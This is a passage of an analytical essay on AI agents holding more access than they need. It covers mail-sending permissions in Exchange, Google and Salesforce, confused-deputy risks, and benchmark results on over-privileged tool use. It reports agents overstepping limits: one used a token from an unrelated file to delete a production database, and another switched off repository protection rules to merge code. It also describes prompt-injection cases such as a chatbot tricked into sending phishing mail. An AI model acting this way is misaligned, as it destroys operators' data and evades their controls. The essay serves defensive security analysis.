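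The "Allow All" grant is the clearest example of excessive scope in the three incidents, but the evidence for it comes from Context.ai, which had an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's settings. Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss how broad the grant was. OX Security, another security company, gives a slightly different account, in which the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in with a work account. The extension had a separate grant to read a user's Google Drive files.

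An office assistant that acts in several applications needs more access than one that only writes text, so products like this invite broad approvals. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security argues in The Hacker News that AI agent companies are attractive targets because they collect broad grants from many customers and are often young, without mature security programs. He seems right about the concentration of access, but the thieves could have used the same method against any vendor with similar tokens. The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) classifies the breach as an AI incident because the attackers got in through an AI tool, though no agent in that tool initiated the intrusion. Vercel's chief executive suspected that the attackers had used AI to work faster, which would concern their own tools rather than the compromised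 one.

The attacker copied the token while the product was still running, so it may not have been stale yet. It became stale at the latest when Context.ai retired the office suite. Trend Micro dates the first use of the token to March and the attacker's entry into Vercel's systems to March or April, so some of the attack may have taken place after the product closed. Context.ai says in its statement that it shut down the servers but doesn't mention canceling its users' approvals at that time. Vercel estimated that the wider compromise might affect hundreds of the application's users in many organizations. In April, about a month after the shutdown, Vercel published the application's identifier and urged Google Workspace administrators to check for it immediately.

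## Authority to send in another person's name

Send-on-behalf authority is any right to send messages in the name of another person or mailbox. Companies grant it so that, for example, an assistant can answer a director's mail or a program can send invoices from the billing address. The hypothetical support agent is only meant to draft replies, but crm-sync gives it this authority for the support and billing mailboxes and the finance director's mailbox.

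### Microsoft's mailbox rights

In Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, one account can have three rights over another's mailbox. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* defines them as follows.

| Right | Read the mailbox | Send from it | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | yes | no | nothing |
| Send As | no | yes | "Billing" |
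| Send on Behalf | no | yes | "crm-sync on behalf of Billing" |

If an account has both sending rights, Exchange uses Send As, and the recipient sees no label. An administrator who wants crm-sync's mail to carry the label must therefore add Send on Behalf and remove Send As. In Practical 365's *Using Send As and Send on Behalf Of with Non-User Mail-Enabled Objects*, Tony Redmond advises allowing about an hour for the change to take effect, because Exchange has to copy the new permissions between its servers and caches old ones.

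According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, only an administrator can grant Send As, but people can grant Send on Behalf for their own mailboxes in Outlook. The finance director could have given crm-sync Send on Behalf in 2019 without telling the IT department.

Despite its name, Full Access alone does not let an account send mail, but the account can still reach other people indirectly. According to UW–Madison's staff guide, *Manage Full Mailbox, Send As, and Send on Behalf of Permissions*, Full Access allows the holder to create drafts and send calendar invitations. A busy director might send an agent's draft without reading it closely.

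Full Access and Send As are more dangerous together. With Send As alone, an agent could write to a supplier from the billing mailbox, but the supplier's reply would arrive in that mailbox, where the billing team might see it and question it. If the agent also had Full Access, it could read the reply and delete it before the team saw it.

The stored copy of a sent message may not alert anyone either. When software signs in as crm-sync and sends a message in the finance director's name, Exchange by default saves the copy in crm-sync's own Sent Items folder, which probably nobody reads. The software can also request that Exchange keep no copy. An administrator can prevent both by setting the director's mailbox to save everything delegates send from it.

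### Sending as anyone in the organization

Mailbox rights apply to one mailbox at a time. Software that sends mail through Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, also needs a Graph permission, and two of these permissions have confusingly similar names.

Mail.Send.Shared is a delegated permission, and the signed-in user must have Send As or Send on Behalf for the mailbox named in the message. If the user has neither, the request fails. An agent that signed in as crm-sync with this permission could send only from crm-sync's own mailbox and the three others.

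Mail.Send comes in a delegated version and an application version, which Microsoft labels "Send mail as any user." An application with the second version doesn't need Send As or Send on Behalf, because it sends the message through the chosen person's mailbox in the normal way. The message has no "on behalf of" label because no delegate is involved. An administrator has to approve the permission. It covers everyone in the organization by default, but administrators can restrict it to named mailboxes.

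Suppose the invented company has 400 mailboxes and gave the agent's mail connection the application version of Mail.Send instead of rights to three mailboxes. The agent's authorities would increase from 35 to 432, of which it would still need only 3. The excess would rise only from 91% to 99%, but the agent could now send mail as the chief executive, the company's lawyer or anyone in human resources. An administrator who listed the rights on the finance director's mailbox would not see this permission, because it is granted to the application, not the mailbox.

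Small pieces of software sometimes receive this permission. WPO365's *Send email using Microsoft Graph with application-level permissions* explains how to grant it to the company's plugin for sending mail from WordPress websites. WPO365 warns customers that there are good reasons not to do so, above all that the permission works for every user in the organization. If an intruder took over a website that only needs to send confirmations from one address, they could also send mail from the other 399 mailboxes.

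### Google Workspace and Salesforce

Google Workspace has a similar arrangement called domain-wide delegation. A super administrator approves a service account for certain scopes, and the account can then use the data of everyone in the company without asking them, as Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* explains. The scopes limit what kinds of data the account can use, but not which users it can impersonate, according to Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices*. If the scopes include sending mail, the account can send as anyone in the company. Google advises companies to avoid domain-wide delegation when another method would work, and to delete approvals they no longer need, such as one for a finished data migration.

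Agent-building software makes this authority easy to use. In Sim, a platform for building automated workflows, a developer who selects such a service account gets a field called "Impersonated Account." If the developer enters Alice's address, the workflow sends mail from Alice's account. Even if the workflow only ever uses Alice's address, its credential also allows sending from other people's accounts.

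Salesforce can send mail without going through a person's mailbox. A company registers an organization-wide email address, such as one for billing, and users can then choose it as the sender. According to Salesforce's *OrgWideEmailAddress*, the settings include a display name and whether every profile can use the address or only specified ones, which is the default. Bassett's *How Salesforce Admins Can Override Default System Email Addresses* adds that automated alerts and workflows can also use these addresses.

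Before anyone can send from an address, someone with access to its mailbox must click a link in a verification email. Salesforce requires this only once per address, not for each message. The restriction by profile would also do little to stop crm-sync, because its administrator profile would probably let it change the setting.

In spring 2026 Salesforce began requiring companies to prove that they own the domains they send from, as its *Immediate Action Required* announced. This makes it harder for an outsider to send mail through Salesforce under a company's domain. But crm-sync would send from the company's verified domain, so its messages would pass.

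### Delegation and impersonation

After a suspicious message, a company needs to find out which program sent it and on whose behalf. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for someone else.

Suppose the support agent obtains a token that lets it act for the finance director. With impersonation, the token names only the director, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the director. With delegation, the token names the director as its subject and the agent as its actor, in a separate "act" field. The receiving system can then record that the agent made the request for the director.

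To get an impersonation token, the agent presents only a token that represents the director. To get a delegation token, it must also present a token that identifies itself, but the server that issues the new token decides whether to name both of them. Delegation makes the agent easier to trace, but it does not limit what the agent can do, because either kind of token can have broad or narrow scopes.

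For the recipient of an email, Send As works like impersonation and Send on Behalf like delegation. The difference is smaller inside the company, because Exchange must identify crm-sync as the signed-in account before it can check whether crm-sync has Send As, so an administrator may be able to find the account in the logs. If several programs shared the account, the administrator would still have to work out whether the support agent or another program had sent the message, and which employee, if any, had prompted it.

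A token can also list earlier actors, which helps when one agent passes a task to another. Jones and colleagues say that systems should ignore these earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the list serves only as a history. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the entries are not individually protected against tampering, so an attacker with two genuine tokens might combine them into a sequence that never happened. McGuinness (2026) adds in a draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that OAuth still has no consistent way to represent such actors in different kinds of token.

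The person who receives an email sees none of this. The token goes to the mail system and is not part of the message.

### Why sending differs from reading

The argument for treating sending as a separate and more serious risk than reading has three premises:

1. Recipients rely on the sender's identity when they decide what to do.
2. A message can commit the organization that appears to have sent it.
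3. Nobody can reliably recall a message.

Attackers act as if recipients rely on the sender's identity. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti. Many customer-service chatbots will email a transcript of a conversation to an address the user types in. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message so that a chatbot mistook him for a real customer, then typed an instruction that made it write and send what was in effect a phishing email. The email was valuable because it came from the company's own support address. He earned more than $50,000 in rewards for his chatbot tests, so the companies evidently took his findings seriously, but he did not test how recipients would respond.

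In many legal systems, a company may have to keep a promise made by someone it allowed to appear authorized, although not every message commits the company. Whether this applies to a promise from an AI agent depends on the country and the circumstances. Even if the company would win in court, it first has to refuse a customer who has the promise in writing. Reading a record doesn't lead customers to expect anything, because nobody outside the company knows that it happened.

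Once a message reaches another organization's mail server, the sender no longer controls that copy. The company can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the original. A leak of a customer list can't be undone either, but an agent that has only read the list has not yet given it to anyone.

If these premises hold, an agent's need to read billing records does not justify letting it send mail from the billing address. The harm a message can do still depends on the mailbox and the recipient, as two invented cases illustrate.

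In one scenario, a customer asks for a $480 refund that the company's policy doesn't allow. The agent misreads the policy and, instead of leaving a draft, sends a promise of the refund from the billing mailbox. The customer has good reason to believe the promise, and a later apology won't undo it. But the email doesn't transfer any money, and keeping the promise would cost the company at most $480. Repetition is a bigger danger. If the agent makes the same mistake on 50 such requests before anyone notices, keeping all the promises would cost $24,000.

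In the other, an attacker plants instructions in a support case, and the agent follows them by writing to an accounts clerk from the finance director's mailbox to ask for an urgent payment of $60,000 to a new bank account. A filter for forged addresses would not flag the message, because it did come from the director's mailbox. The message tells an employee to spend the company's money rather than promising anything to an outsider, and by the time the director hears of the transfer, the bank may be unable to reverse it. The transfer could cost two and a half times as much as the 50 refunds.

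The company can reduce the second risk without changing the agent's access by requiring clerks to confirm new bank details by phone or a second person to approve large payments. An email in the director's name is then no longer enough to move money. There is no equivalent check on the refund promise, because a customer who gets one from the billing department is unlikely to phone to confirm it.

### Is an "on behalf of" label enough?

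A clerk who received a payment request from "crm-sync on behalf of Finance Director" might well hesitate, but showing that label may not be an adequate substitute for restricting the agent's access.

The label does help, and it is free. Replies go to the director's mailbox, not crm-sync, so a clerk who writes back to ask about the payment has a good chance of reaching the director. A company that has to let software send in someone's name should therefore prefer Send on Behalf to Send As.

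But the label doesn't appear under Send As or the application version of Mail.Send, which give the broadest access. Where it does appear, it identifies the account that sent the message but doesn't show whether the director approved it. Directors' assistants send mail this way every day, and clerks get used to acting on it. Customers are probably even less suspicious, because they expect billing mail to come from software and don't know what crm-sync is. Recipients also see the label only after the message has arrived, so the company depends on each of them to catch a mistake that it could have prevented by removing the permission.

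### Published cases

No well-sourced public account has yet emerged of an AI agent sending email under rights inherited from an older account. This is only weak evidence that it is rare, because companies have little reason to publicize such a message and, if it went out under Send As, may not have realized that an agent sent it. The opportunity is also growing. In August 2026 Anthropic let its assistant Claude send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user's confirmation, if the user turns this on. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) lists no incidents from this feature.

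The best-documented case of an agent sending unapproved mail involved Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that it had sent a message from her account without checking with her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct AI Personal Assistant Reportedly Sent Email From Moxxie Ventures Founder's Account*. The message was harmless, but Stanton disconnected the assistant from her email. Spear Street later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. Stanton had connected the account herself, so the assistant had not inherited its access. The database entry rests on a single news report.

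Accounts differ on what else Instinct did. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the assistant read inboxes after users revoked its access. The AI Incident Database more carefully says that Instinct searched copies of one user's emails that it had kept from before it was disconnected. Nobody confirmed that it could still access the mailbox.

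A report of a May 2026 incident looks closer to the invented payment request but is much less reliable. The security company Aviatrix describes an agent that used delegated permissions in Microsoft's systems to email an outsider with the subject line "Here is your invoice." The sender's address belonged to "ContosoCorp," and Microsoft uses Contoso as a fictional company in its documentation, so the message may have come from a test or demonstration.

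Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells the nearest case to inherited access, which happened to Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts, which it could read but not change. He told it to post only in a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team." On its first run, it posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Mac had connected Slack for a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. His head of product thought Mac had meant to post the company's bank balance, so he apparently took the message as Mac's own. Mac then disconnected everything, including his calendars, banking and payments.

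## How agents use excess access without an attacker

Even when no attacker is involved, an agent can misuse excess access while looking for a way to finish its task. Shane Mac's agent did this while working on a task he had given it. By contrast, the people who stole tokens from Klue and Drift chose what to do with the access they found.

Spare permissions arguably matter more once an agent holds them, because an agent chooses its own calls instead of making fixed ones as conventional code does. If a call fails, the agent tries alternatives, and an alternative may need more authority than the original call. An agent is therefore more likely to use a spare permission than the integration it replaces.

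Suppose the hypothetical support agent tries to save a draft reply and gets a timeout error. The old marketing tool would have retried or stopped, because its programmers wrote no other response. The agent might retry too, but crm-sync can also send mail from the support mailbox, so the agent could instead send the customer a reply that no employee had checked.

The premise about conventional software is only roughly true. A clean-up script with a mistyped folder name will delete the wrong folder, and peter.g's Docusign integration used its permission to modify every record. But fixed code uses its permissions only in the ways written into it, and a reviewer can list every kind of call it makes by reading it.

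The argument applies mainly to agents with general-purpose tools, such as a command line, because a narrow tool gives an agent few calls to choose from. General-purpose tools can also let an agent find credentials that nobody meant it to have.

Two incidents and a set of experiments offer evidence on whether agents respond to failure by seeking more authority.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described an incident there in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

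The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an API token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's API accepted it for every operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, with no confirmation step, and PocketOS's production database was deleted nine seconds later.

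The backups PocketOS relied on were in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the company had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to pick up vehicles. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway eventually recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's April 27 message announcing this. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, omits the recovery and describes a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote that Railway still had no answer about recovery after 30 hours, but by then his customers were working again from the old copy.

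Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes this. It says that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, and that this one had the broadest scope available. It concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

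Even the narrower tokens might not have helped. As Abdelwahab describes them, they are limited in where they work but not in which operations they allow. A token for changing the domains of PocketOS's live service would have needed access to the live project, so it might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside it. The reply also quoted one of the agent's written rules, which banned destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. The rule as quoted did not cover the deletion, because a request to Railway isn't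 a git command.

Nobody gave the agent this token, so a review of the accounts and tokens that PocketOS had assigned to the agent would have missed it. This is why the definition of effective authority includes any credential the agent can reach.

Abdelwahab correctly points out that Railway's API treated the request as it would have treated one from an automated deployment job, and a badly written job could also have deleted the volume. But a programmer would be unlikely to write a job that responds to a credential mismatch by searching unrelated files for a token and using it to delete storage. The incident supports the argument about agents in this respect, though it is a single case that became famous because it went so badly.

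Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, and Railway (2026) extended this delay to deletions made through the API. A volume deleted by mistake through the API can now be recovered during that time, but a token with the broadest scope can still request the deletion.

### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

An earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is harder to interpret because the company disputes the published account. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the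 engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second incident, involving another AI tool. Amazon told reporters that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

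Both sides agree that the engineer's access was too broad. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and if the report is right, an AI tool's decision to delete was also a cause.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. That is true, but a person might have been less likely to solve the problem by deleting the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense whether or not using an AI tool made the mistake more likely.

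### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this behavior in simulation. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios. In each one, the agent gets a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are standard tools with limited permissions. The other three are high-privilege tools, which use an administrator's access, skip a safeguard, expose more data than necessary, affect more people or systems, or make a lasting change where a temporary one would do.

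An agent might have a good reason to use a powerful tool if the standard ones were inadequate. To rule this out, the researchers had two language models check that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers discarded doubtful scenarios. The researchers also tested one of these two models, GPT-5.2, so the remaining scenarios may slightly favor it.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A second call works, and the high-privilege tools work every time. The agent has five turns. The researchers count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried all three standard ones.

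In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried a standard enrollment tool and got an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying or using one of the two other standard tools it had not yet tried, it used an administrator's tool that forced the enrollment through without the usual checks.

The table shows the percentage of over-privileged scenarios for each of the eleven models in the main test, overall and for three of the five kinds of high-privilege tool. The overall figures for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM are weighted averages of their results for all five kinds.

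| Model | All scenarios | Administrator's access | Skipping a safeguard | Affecting more people or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 83.5 | 87.1 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 18.2 |
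| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Six of the eleven models used more privilege than they needed in over 30% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 25 times the lowest. Every model used administrator tools more readily than tools that affect more people or systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer actions that loosen the constraints on them. Another possible reason is that a tool for changing every customer's record seems clearly wrong for a request about one customer, while an administrator tool for changing one record seems suitable. Either way, an administrator profile like crm-sync's gives an agent the kind of excess access that these models used most.

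GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool in 53 scenarios, 48 of them after at least one harmless error. It chose such a tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This is the best evidence for the premise that agents look for more authority when a call fails.

The percentages don't predict how often a deployed agent would do this. The simulation used invented tools and scripted errors, and real tools rarely all fail on first use. The agents were also allowed to use all six tools, and their basic instructions did not mention privilege. But a company creates much the same situation when it connects an agent to an account with more access than the agent needs.

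### Training models to prefer less privilege

General safety training did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This isn't very surprising, because enrolling a student is a harmless request, and learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model which tool to use for harmless ones.

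The researchers then trained three small Qwen models to prefer less privilege. The models first learned from about 2,000 worked examples in which an agent compares its tools, recognizes a temporary error and stays with the standard tools. They then practiced on about 1,200 other tasks, and each attempt was scored. The basic score was 1 for finishing with standard tools alone and −1 for using a high-privilege tool too early. An agent that used a high-privilege tool only after trying every standard tool without finishing the task got 0.3.

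After this training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use fell from 64.9% in the main test to 27.0%. The rate fell to 39.7% in Qwen3-4B and to 18.9% in a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before acting. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on three general tests.

These are substantial reductions, but the practice tasks closely resembled the test. In both, a standard tool failed once and then worked. The models may partly have learned that a second attempt succeeds, but a real service can stay down for hours. Even the best of the three still used a high-privilege tool too early in nearly one in five scenarios.

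### Telling models how powerful their tools are

Most companies can't retrain the models they use, but they can change the tool descriptions. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), using all 544 scenarios and eight models. They labelled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, so the label for an administrator's tool might be "administer, cost 9/10". In separate runs, they gave the model a written instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. In other runs, they used both the instruction and the labels.

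Labels alone reduced over-privileged selection by up to 19.3 percentage points, in Qwen3.5-397B. To test whether the content of the labels mattered, the researchers replaced them with notes in the same format about each tool's response time. The notes did not significantly reduce over-privileged selection in any model, and in DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose by 12.1 points.

The reduction is less impressive than it sounds. ToolPrivBench does not count a high-privilege tool that an agent uses after trying each standard tool once, even though a retry would have worked. The follow-up counted these cases separately. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, as percentages of scenarios, were:

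| Added information | High-privilege tool used early | Used after trying all standard tools | Finished without one | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 2.9 | 36.4 | 51.1 | 9.6 |

With labels alone, the model worked through the standard tools first but still usually went on to use a high-privilege one. With both the labels and the instruction, it finished without a high-privilege tool in 51.1% of scenarios, up from 18.8%. This was the largest improvement in the study, but GPT-5.2 reached a higher rate with the instruction alone, rising from 50.9% to 68.9%.

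The separate count also changes how restrained some models seem. With no added information, Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool early in only 18.0% of scenarios, but eventually used one in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually used one in only 7.9%. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it finished 19.9% of its tasks. In the study, stopping counts as a failure to finish. Stopping would be right for the invented support agent, because an employee can still write a missing reply after the agent stops, while a sent reply can't be taken back.

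The follow-up also tested the three smaller models without the temporary errors. Qwen3-8B then used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% early use when the errors were present. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% in both versions. It often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, so its low rate is partly due to failing to do the task.

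Labels would probably be less accurate in practice than in the main experiment, where they separated standard from high-privilege tools in every scenario. This may not matter much, because in a smaller test on 100 scenarios, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the labels with random numbers. A company that writes its own tool descriptions could add labels in an afternoon. Parkinson and colleagues still recommend them only as a supplement to limits enforced outside the model.

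### Evidence from deployed agents

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Pluto Security on agents in use at companies. Pluto's software examined AI conversations from September and October 2026 and produced 74,037 findings that it rated medium risk or higher. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent used tools it legitimately had in a way that put data or systems at risk. Under 1% involved prompt injection that hijacked the agent's goal.

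In a case that closely resembles the behavior in ToolPrivBench, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned the rules back on. Its account evidently had permission to change the rules as well as the code.

The percentages are shares of findings, not of conversations or of incidents that caused harm, and an automated system assigned the risk ratings. Tool misuse isn't the same as excess authority, because an agent can misuse a permission it needs. Prompt injection may be harder to detect than a risky command, which would make its share look too small, and a rare attack can do more damage than many careless shortcuts. Pluto also reports that an agent had deleted a folder and everything in it on 47% of the machines with a critical alert. Its researchers describe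 these as pattern matches they have not confirmed as attacks, and developers routinely delete whole folders of temporary files. The data supports the modest conclusion that agents often take risky actions with access they already have, without an attacker's help.

Many coding agents ask a person before they run a command, but in 94% of the organizations with heavy agent use in Pluto's data, at least one session ran with these prompts switched off. The prompts may offer little protection even when they are on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of them, and that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. Most of the approved requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones users approved.

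### Will better models solve the problem?

Newer models seem to use excess access less. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task, much as the token in an unrelated file helped the agent at PocketOS. After reaching outside, recent Claude models behaved badly far less often than earlier ones. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests.

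The ToolPrivBench results differ so much between models that a company can reduce its risk considerably by choosing one that scores better. Simple measures also help without a change of model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that measures such as explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model made it reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

Without those measures, recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to elicit this behavior, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work.

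A good average is also weak evidence about the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was running Claude Opus 4.6, a different model from the same family and generation. Nobody has published an Opus result on the benchmark, but a company that chose Opus because of Sonnet's score would have had false confidence.

Companies also give better models more access. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely while the potential damage keeps growing. It says that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

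Suppose the invented company first lets its agent send mail only from the billing mailbox, where a bad message costs $480, and the agent sends one in every 1,000 cases. The expected loss is 48 cents per case. A new model makes the mistake a tenth as often, so the company also gives the agent access to the finance director's mailbox, where a bad message could cost $60,000. If every mistake now happened there, the expected loss would be $6 per case, more than twelve times as high as before, even though the new model makes fewer mistakes.

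## When an agent has more access than the person directing it

The agent at PocketOS used excess access without anyone asking it to. An agent with excess access can also become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, an employee might ask the agent for a record they have no permission to open, or an outsider might write instructions into a message that the agent later reads.

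### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story behind the name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to every file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

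The obvious fixes don't work well. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file, its programmers would have to add another exception for each new sensitive file. If it refused to write anywhere in SYSX, it would block users entitled to put output there. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and couldn't specify which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

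Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that one to write the output. A user with no right to change the billing records would not have a capability for them, so could not supply one.

This flaw is harder to fix in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which authority each line of code should use and lacked only a way to express it. In an agent, a language model selects which authority to use as it works. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's authority may pass through several people and programs, and that a hostile request can arrive inside a document instead of as an explicit command.

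### A request from an employee

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the employee's case precisely. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and:

the agent has permission for the resource AND the user does not

In its example, an employee asks the agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative tasks, so it answers.

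Suppose Lee, a trainee at the invented company, is allowed to read only the cases she owns. She asks the support agent to summarize a refund dispute that belongs to the billing team.

| Step | Permissions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee opens the agent | Lee's | allowed, because all support staff may use it |
| The agent's tool requests the dispute | crm-sync's | allowed, because the account can view all data |
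| The agent shows Lee its summary | none | Lee reads it |

Lee's limits stop applying at the second step, when the tool's code attaches crm-sync's credential. The request doesn't identify Lee, so the database cannot apply her limits. If she had searched the database herself, she would have found nothing. She may not know that the dispute is off limits to her.

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that an agent's access control lists only control who can use the agent, although people often assume they define what it can do.

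Removing crm-sync's 32 excess authorities would not solve this problem. The agent's job includes reading cases, and a shared account must be able to read every case that any of its users might ask about. If 20 employees own 50 cases each, the account needs access to all 1,000 cases, though each employee is allowed to read only 50 of them. A developer could make the tool filter its results for each employee, but would then have to copy the database's sharing rules into the tool and keep the copy up to date.

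An agent can also be in Lee's position. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent that has it. The second agent may well comply, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

### Running each call as the employee

The company can restore Lee's limits by having the agent make each request with a token issued for the employee who asked. The database then checks Lee's permissions at the second step and doesn't return the dispute. Salesforce describes this result in its training material, where a manager and an employee can use the same agent and each sees only the data their own role permits.

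For outside agents, Salesforce rules out a login method that would run every call as one service account, because the company would lose the limits on each person's access and the record of who did what. A separate token for each person also makes access easier to revoke. If Lee leaves, an administrator can cancel her token without interrupting anyone else's work.

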